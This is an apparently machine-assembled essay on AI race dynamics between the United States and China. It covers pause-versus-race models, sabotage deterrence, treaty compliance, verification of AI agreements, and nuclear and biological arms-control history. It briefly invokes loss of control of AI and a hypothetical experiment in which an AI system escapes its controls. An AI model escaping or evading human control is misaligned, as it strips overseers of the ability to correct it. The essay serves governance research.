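Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Typical forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5%. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. The 15% figure lies between these figures but was not calculated from them.

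The worked example is very sensitive to this choice:

| Risk added by each racer | Racing dominates if *C* is below | Pausing dominates if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.00 | 9.50 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.17 |

In Roussel's model, a fall from 15% to 5% raises the lower threshold by less, from about 1.6 to 2.9, because a racer that takes fewer risks also gains less speed.

A more serious problem is that the researchers in these surveys estimated how likely AI is to turn out badly, while the model depends on how much danger racing adds, which nobody has estimated well. Roussel and his co-authors treat a pause as perfectly safe. If careful development would still go wrong 10% of the time, and racing raised this to 15%, racing would add only five percentage points. The added danger could also be more than 15% if the researchers expected more caution than a real race would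 allow.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Another author, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

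Roussel and his co-authors also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. These are good evidence that concern became respectable, but weaker evidence that the people who would decide whether to race share it. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

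### States are not single players

All these models treat a country as one decision-maker that weighs everything its people stand to gain or lose. But leaders don't bear all the harm their decisions cause. Suppose *C* is 4 for a country, so it should pause whatever its rival does. A president who gives only half weight to harm that would come after leaving office will act as if *C* were 2, and race. A company has an even stronger reason to discount a catastrophe, because it can lose only what it owns, while other people bear most of the harm. Roussel and colleagues accept that the four-year American election cycle could favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

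Domestic politics can also make a government more cautious. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the people controlling a superintelligence could stage a coup, a president or party leader has a personal reason to slow an AI project that someone else runs.

Abraham and her co-authors assume that countries guide their companies' choices. If companies decide for themselves, each country may contain several racers, and in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, extra teams usually increase the danger. An agreement between two governments would then achieve little unless each could make its own companies follow it.

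### When rivals disagree about the danger

In the published models, both states also have the same estimate of *C*, though Roussel and colleagues suggest that later work should let the estimates differ. If they do differ, one government that underrates the danger can start a race that the other does not want. In the worked example, suppose the American government puts *C* at 2.5 and the Chinese government puts it at 1. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer a joint pause, but it races too because it expects China to race.

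If the American estimate were 4, the United States would pause and let China race. This would be the right choice by its own judgment, because joining the race would only add to the danger, though few politicians would find it easy to defend.

Two governments can also race because each misjudges the other. If both put *C* at 2.5 but each believes its rival puts it at 1, both will race, although a frank conversation could have shown them that neither wanted to.

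Frank talks about the danger are hard to arrange, however, because a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate. As with signals of peaceful intent, a government is more convincing if it gives something up, for example by delaying a system that its armed forces want, than if it only talks. Sharing evidence that others can check may also help. An experiment in which an AI system escapes its controls is alarming no matter who paid for it, as long as the other side can repeat the experiment.

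### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither trust nor fear of catastrophe stops a state from racing, a rival might threaten to wreck its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superpowers will end up doing this, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that builds a very powerful AI endangers everyone's survival if it loses control of the AI, and has other states at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

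*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks to corrupting a rival's models, and then to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might deter states from provocative projects.

Sabotage can deter a state from racing only if it leaves the state worse off than if it had never raced. In the worked example with *C* at 1, racing alone is worth 0.70 and a joint pause 0.5. Suppose that sabotage works half the time and destroys enough equipment to leave the racer with 0.3. The racer then expects 0.5 from racing, no more than from pausing. But if sabotage only put the racer back where it started, at 0.5, the racer would still expect to gain by racing. A cyberattack that delays a project by a few weeks is therefore unlikely to deter anyone.

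*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes as precedents. These show that states will sabotage a dangerous project, but not that threats of sabotage deter one. Germany was already at war with its attackers, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea still has its arsenal.

A deterrent threat also needs a clear trigger. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that satellites can help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centres but can't show which algorithms run inside them. Judging a rival's progress will get harder as developers keep their best models for internal use for longer. If a government reacts to every large data centre, it will threaten ordinary business, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Spies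 inside the leading project would help, but a state can't count on always having them.

Even with a clear trigger, the rival has to believe the attack will come. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. Covert cyberattacks are easier to believe in, because the attacker can deny them and the victim can choose not to retaliate. But states can improve their defences against hackers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would have to rely on threats of physical attack, which would be much less stable. Sabotage is probably better seen as a way to delay a rival than as a replacement for an agreement.

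### Attacking before a rival succeeds

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to head off an attack that seems imminent. States have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A race to superintelligence could create the same fear.

Delaney uses James Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states fight to explain why bargaining might fail to prevent such a war. If the stronger of two states has an 80% chance of winning a war, the weaker could hand over 80% of what is at stake, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. The deal can fail if they disagree about the odds, or if one can't trust the other to keep to it. Superintelligence makes trust especially difficult, because a state with a decisive advantage could break any earlier promise without being punished. A government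 that would gladly accept a share of a rival's new wealth might still attack, because it has no guarantee that the rival will share. Delaney's personal judgement is that if only one state builds superintelligence, it has a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage.

The danger of nuclear war is a strong reason not to attack a rival's AI programme. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war and subjugation are equally bad, and is certain that an attack would stop the programme. It should attack only if the chance of subjugation without an attack is greater than the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the attack might fail, the chance of subjugation has to be higher still. A government that doubts whether superintelligence is coming will rarely think the chance is high enough.

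That could change in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players can't die in a war game, so they may be more willing to fight than real leaders. Taiwan makes a crisis more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

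Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, but that would be difficult with huge data centres and power supplies. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race must be close, which would leave the United States little time to spend on safety. The more strongly both governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, the more reason one has to race and the other has to attack.

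A state can also prepare to live with a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. This would make losing less harmful. In the worked example, raising the value of losing from 0 to 0.5 lowers the point at which racing stops being the dominant strategy from 2.33 to 0.67. A government could take these measures without its rival's agreement, although a nervous rival might mistake the new defences for preparations to attack.

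## Whether states keep promises not to build weapons

A government can prepare on its own for a rival's success, but a joint pause in AI development requires a promise from the rival and some reason to believe it. The closest evidence on whether states keep such promises comes from arms control, where states have sometimes promised not to build weapons their rivals feared.

### Why a signature is not enough

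In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon compares two states to two gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

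This commitment problem can arise even when states know each other's motives perfectly, as they do in Fearon's model but not in a security dilemma. They can't trust a promise, because both can see that one of them will later gain by breaking it.

The problem is worst when one state is about to become much stronger. In an example based on Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year and value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and would lose 1 from the fighting, so attacking now is worth 4. If it waits a year, its chance falls to 20%, fighting is worth only 1, and the rising state has no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, waiting is worth only 1.9, which is 1 this year plus 90% of 1 next year. The declining state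 therefore attacks, although both would do better with a lasting compromise.

If its chance of winning instead fell by five percentage points a year for six years, the stronger state could make up for each year's decline with a concession, and neither side would need to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and wars over things that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights. Promises about AI should therefore be easier to believe if AI changes the balance of power gradually, and hardest if one state could gain a decisive advantage within months.

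Signing a treaty does little to ensure that a state will keep its promise, because a government that plans to cheat can sign as easily as an honest one. A promise is more credible if voters or a parliament would punish a leader for breaking it. A rising state can also give up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting their rivals take territory in compensation. The equivalent for AI might be sharing chips or access to the best models.

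### Whether treaties change what states do

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states tend to comply with their treaties. They reasoned that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that many breaches come from vague wording or a shortage of money and staff rather than a decision to cheat. They thought nobody could establish the overall level of compliance empirically, and offered the tendency to comply as a reasonable assumption for research.

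Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this shows treaties work. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A country that plans to build 20 missiles a year can promise to build no more than 25 and keep its word without changing its plans. They expect treaties that require a real change in behavior to need enforcement. Forgoing superintelligence would be a very large change for a government that wanted it, so a good record of keeping undemanding treaties gives little reason to expect that government to keep a promise to forgo it.

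Jana von Stein asked in 2005 whether treaties constrain states or merely screen them. A treaty screens if it attracts states that were already willing to comply, and constrains if it changes the conduct of states that were not. She re-examined Beth Simmons's study of countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. These countries mostly kept their promise, but the IMF had discouraged countries from making it until they were ready. After von Stein accounted for how signatories already differed from other countries, the promise itself seemed to have little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that they still found an effect when they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed.

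Such disputes are hard to settle even for payment rules, on which the IMF reports every year. Beth Simmons later wrote that scholars had become more concerned with testing specific mechanisms than with defending a school of thought, and that they had far better data than before. Promises not to build weapons are harder to study, because a state that breaks one tries to keep the evidence secret.

The share of signatories that comply with a treaty says little about whether the treaty constrains them. Suppose 90 of a treaty's 100 members do not have the banned weapon. If 85 of those 90 never wanted it, the treaty stopped at most five. States that became more tempted after signing, perhaps because a new enemy appeared or the weapon improved, provide better evidence. If such a state still held back, and its archives show that officials rejected the weapon because of the treaty, the treaty probably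 constrained it. When a state had closed its programme years before signing, the treaty only recorded a decision already made.

The superpowers' arms treaties are hard to classify in this way because each side had several reasons to sign. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer writes that states use arms control to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that the Nixon administration combined these aims in negotiating the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Cameron adds in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A state that keeps a treaty to preserve its advantage over third countries is acting much as a realist would expect.

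Some writers go further and argue that serious arms control between rivals cannot work. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, says the United States and its opponents cannot agree on meaningful limits because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its opponents want to overturn it. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that also published Trachtenberg's article, criticises Washington for observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Washington often does this, it is evidence against the strong claim that rivalry always forces a great power to match what its rival does.

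### Inspections that reveal too much

A state that fears secret cheating could ask to inspect its rival, and the rival could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. This rarely happens, even though arming is expensive and both sides could save money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

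Their model gives the minimum amount of monitoring a deal needs. In each period, a state that cheats pays a cost *k* and has a probability *λ* of completing the weapon, which would leave it better off by *G* than if it were caught. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability *τ*. The most that the deal can offer the state for complying is *S*. Ignoring the small discount for time, the state keeps its promise if

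(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 20, *λ* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5. Monitoring then needs at least a 22% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that *G* is 40, the figure rises to 67%. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a state that already has a hundred.

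Openness also has a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no arrangement will satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting the weapon. With good enough monitoring, a state would learn of cheating as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Anarchy and distrust are present in this case too, so in Coe and Vaynman's account neither is enough to make arms control fail. The result is less reassuring for AI if a deal slows a state's response to cheating. A government that had disbanded its research teams under an agreement might need months to rebuild them, and its rival could use that time to get ahead.

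Iraq shows how the trade-off can lead to war. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid weapons work and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to open its AI laboratories may likewise be protecting secrets other than a banned weapons programme.

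Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could watch the work and no inspectors were needed. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have found how few weapons and supplies it had.

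The superpowers got around the problem in the 1987 treaty that abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials had proposed early on that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, but then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

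Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", but they don't count agreements. They calculate that the three rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore obstructed agreement in some of the most expensive arms races in history, but we can't tell from three chosen cases how often it is the main obstacle. Saddam also had an unusually strong reason to keep inspectors out, because he feared for his life.

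### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been making since the Second World War. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and restricted research to defence. He did not wait for a Soviet promise in return, although the United States was fighting in Vietnam and competing with the Soviet Union in nuclear missiles. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

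The Soviet government then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme as a whole probably employed about 60,000 people at its height. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation. Many of these figures come from former insiders, who may have exaggerated, but American experts later visited Stepnogorsk and helped dismantle it.

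In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but could not prove them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists who studied the Sverdlovsk outbreak found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day.

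The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same rivalry and signed the same treaty, so neither the rivalry nor the treaty can explain why they behaved so differently. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. Germs acted slowly and their effects depended on the weather, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries threaten richer ones. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, but its leaders did not reach the same conclusion.

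Domestic politics explains more of the difference. Soviet scientists, notably the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon. This brought money to a field that earlier political interference had damaged. The armed forces and several ministries also benefited from the work. Rivalry contributed too, because many Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and the Americans had continued in secret.

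Breaking the promise was also much easier in Moscow than in Washington. In 1975 American senators revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, and questioned the agency's director about it in public. In the Soviet Union, tens of thousands of people worked on banned weapons for nearly two decades without a newspaper or parliament exposing them. The Soviet government, unlike the American one, therefore had very little reason to expect political damage at home from a breach.

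The American decision to give up biological weapons is evidence against the strong claim, but it does not clearly refute it. The United States had already built the weapons, and its rival might have kept its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could infect people across very large areas. But the president thought the weapons had little military value, so he was not giving up something he badly wanted.

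The United States had stopped making biological weapons before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so it was promising to do what it had already chosen to do. The convention failed to constrain the Soviet Union. There is some evidence that it may have constrained the United States later, because the Americans did not start making the weapons again when they learned the scale of the Soviet programme, or as genetic engineering made better ones possible. But they might have remained uninterested, and it's hard to tell without the relevant archives.

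The convention also seems to be an exception to Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts no deal when spying is inadequate and inspection is dangerous. The two governments could agree because neither had to give up anything it wanted. A state that doesn't want a weapon will keep its promise without monitoring, and one that intends to cheat can sign if nobody will check.

A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors have to look closely to tell the difference, which can expose military and commercial secrets. This problem hampered later attempts to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but Russia would not open its military laboratories, and American companies worried about their trade secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system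 for the convention, arguing that it would expose defensive research and commercial secrets while failing to catch cheats.

### What inspectors could check in AI

AI has some features that made battleships easy to monitor and some that made biological weapons hard to monitor. Leading developers train their systems on very large numbers of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. A government would struggle to hide a site of that size from satellites.

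| | What inspectors could check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres** | Location, size and cooling equipment | Which programs are running inside |
| **Electricity** | How much a site uses and when | Whether it is training a new model or serving customers |
| **Chips** | How many a site has, and what a sample of them is doing | Chips that nobody declared |
| **Algorithms** | Very little without access to the code | Improvements that let a developer do more with fewer chips |
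| **Internal use** | Records and staff, if the developer allows it | A powerful model that only its developer uses |

Checking chips could work quite well if inspectors knew where the chips were. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a banned project. If inspectors could tell what a chip was being used for, checking 300 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 used for the project. But if the project used smuggled chips at an undeclared site, inspectors could check all million declared chips and find nothing.

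Better algorithms weaken limits on chips. Suppose new methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. A limit that stopped a dangerous project when the treaty was signed would soon permit it. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary businesses.

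Internal use of AI may be the hardest to monitor. A developer could train a permitted model and then run thousands of copies to do AI research. To an outside observer, the chips would look just as busy as if the copies were answering customers' questions.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and anyone inspecting it closely enough to tell them apart would learn other valuable secrets. An inspector at a nuclear reactor, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or financial system. They therefore reject proposals for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the general models on which many AI products depend, since inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use.

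Other researchers are looking for something like the missile-factory sensor, a check that answers one question and reveals little else. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would store occasional records of the model they were training. The developer would later describe the training and show inspectors a sample of it in a secure facility. The inspectors would rerun the sample to check whether the results matched the records. They could then confirm, without taking the model away, that the developer had followed the rules, but both sides would have to trust the chips and the facility.

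In a 2025 RAND report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules for projects using thousands of advanced chips, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology. Insiders may matter more than the report's emphasis on hardware suggests. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed much of what Iraq had hidden.

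Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger against inspections that require full access to models than against narrower checks, which might still be enough to verify compliance. But if one hidden project could win a decisive advantage, even a small chance of missing it might be too much. Roussel and colleagues concede that a joint pause could fail for lack of verification even if it were in both countries' interests.

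Openness would also pose different risks for the two countries. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the United States should find inspections easier to accept, because private companies own most of its large data centres and its press already reveals much. China's government keeps more information secret and would have more to lose from foreign inspectors. But American companies have valuable trade secrets, and some also work for the armed forces. A neutral inspectorate could help only if each government believed the other's spies had not infiltrated it.

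Vaynman and Volpe would rather regulate how armed forces use AI than limit AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies whose members would make military systems easy to recognise, for example by giving them digital watermarks or special hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets, much as American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

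Such rules might keep an autonomous warship distinguishable from a cargo ship, which would make later limits on autonomous warships easier to check. They would do much less about a race to superintelligence, because a state planning to cheat would leave the watermark off its systems. Vaynman and Volpe also say their cartel could work only if being first to AGI gave no state a massive advantage over its rivals, and supporters of racing expect it to give that advantage.

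## Nuclear weapons: who built them, who stopped and why

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that great powers expect to change the balance of power, and archives now open show what many officials were thinking. The early years support the strong claim. By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb. By then, the American government had also broken a promise to its closest ally, and an ambitious plan to put the technology under international control had collapsed.

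### The promise to Britain

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred each country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. It also committed them to share scientific information fully, but only to finish the wartime project. A year later, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a private note that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. In November 1945 Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada.

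Britain then asked for help building a reactor to make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and the Americans refused. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum, gives their reasons. Truman said he had understood the promise to cover only basic science and nobody had told him otherwise. His officials worried that a reactor in Britain would be exposed in a war, and that a new agreement would disrupt talks at the United Nations.

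In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress banned the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until it declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. A new civilian commission took ownership of all the country's fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

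Britain was already moving towards a bomb before this law passed, so the law did not start the effort. A British Academy chronology shows that ministers approved a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale in December 1945, eight months before the law. In October 1946, two economic ministers argued that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he won. A small group of ministers approved work on the weapon itself in January 1947. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) notes that the spending ministers were not at the meeting. Those present feared the Soviet Union, and NATO was still two years away, but they also wanted independence from Washington. Britain tested its bomb in 1952.

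This gives realists some support. The United States withheld help from a country it did not fear in order to keep an advantage, and Britain concluded that it had to look after itself. But the wartime promises were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when they voted, so the case is better evidence about private assurances between leaders than about public commitments. Also, Britain had never promised to do without the bomb.

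The Americans came back more because of Britain's bargaining power than because of the promises. Britain was receiving half of the new uranium ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the two countries agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and would exchange information with Britain in nine areas. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right to block American use of the bomb. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb.

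### A plan to take the bomb away from states

While the United States was turning Britain down, it was publicly committed to international control of atomic energy. The State Department asked five consultants to work out how to achieve it. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

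The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 began by rejecting a simple ban on nuclear weapons. Peaceful and military atomic work share many steps, so a state that had promised to stay peaceful could change its mind halfway, and its neighbours would have only its promise to rely on. Inspection alone could not solve this. A single uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to know the technology as well as the people trying to deceive them, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for other people's bad faith. A state that suspected its neighbour would also be tempted to start a secret programme as a precaution.

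Barnard and his co-authors therefore proposed that states hand over the dangerous work to an international authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep safer activities such as medical research. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions, because running its own uranium plant would break the rules whatever the purpose. The plan was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction.

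The United States would have kept some protection during the changeover. It would have released its secrets in stages, and the officials who reviewed the plan estimated that the first release might save a capable country one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The plan also did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he insisted that no great power should be able to use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules. He thought a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the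 whole system was working. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban the bomb first, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. According to an American summary in an archive run by the rights group ICAAD, states would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union would have kept its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

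The quarrel was largely about who should go first. Under Baruch's schedule, the Soviet Union would open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs, and then depend on the Americans to disarm as promised. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Either way, the commitment problem remained, because one side had to give up its protection and trust the other to follow. Rivals can sometimes get around this problem by taking small steps in turn, but that is difficult when one side has a handful of bombs and the other has none.

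A better schedule might not have helped the talks on international control of atomic energy. OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history, quotes the US embassy in Moscow on the Soviet Union's "own gigantic atomic research project", which the Soviets showed no intention of abandoning. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting them to succeed. The Americans did little to change his mind, and tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946 while the delegates were still talking. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that some of the support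 may be cynical.

### The hydrogen bomb

Two months after the Soviet test, the American government considered not building a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as destructive as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build one. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in promising not to build the weapon. Checking compliance would have required few inspectors, because a hydrogen bomb had to be tested and other countries could detect the test from far away.

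On 31 January 1950, Truman asked his senior officials whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and within minutes he decided to go ahead with developing one. The United States tested its bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

This is probably the best case for the strong claim. A great power had a real option not to build a technology within its reach, and its leader gave his rival's likely behaviour as the reason for going ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Moscow would have treated American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

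Even so, the advisers faced the same rival as the president and reached the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union even if it built the new weapon first. If they were right, the United States could have waited for a Soviet test at little risk. Truman never made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

### India and North Korea

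A vague promise left India room to test a nuclear device. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it, and India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The excuse was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had been studying how to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosives. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any such test as a breach, and it cut off nuclear cooperation after the explosion.

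Rivalry with China explains part of India's decision to build nuclear weapons. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. But India did not test one until nearly ten years later, and did not test again until 1998. These long gaps suggest that fear was not its main motive.

North Korea broke a much clearer promise, which it made in 1985 by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

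In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year, then froze its plutonium work under a 1994 agreement with the United States. That agreement collapsed after American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had lost its Soviet protector in 1991 and still faced American troops across the border, so rivalry explains its actions well. Its promises delayed the bomb, since the freeze kept its reactor shut for eight years, but they did not change what its leaders wanted.

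### The countries that stopped

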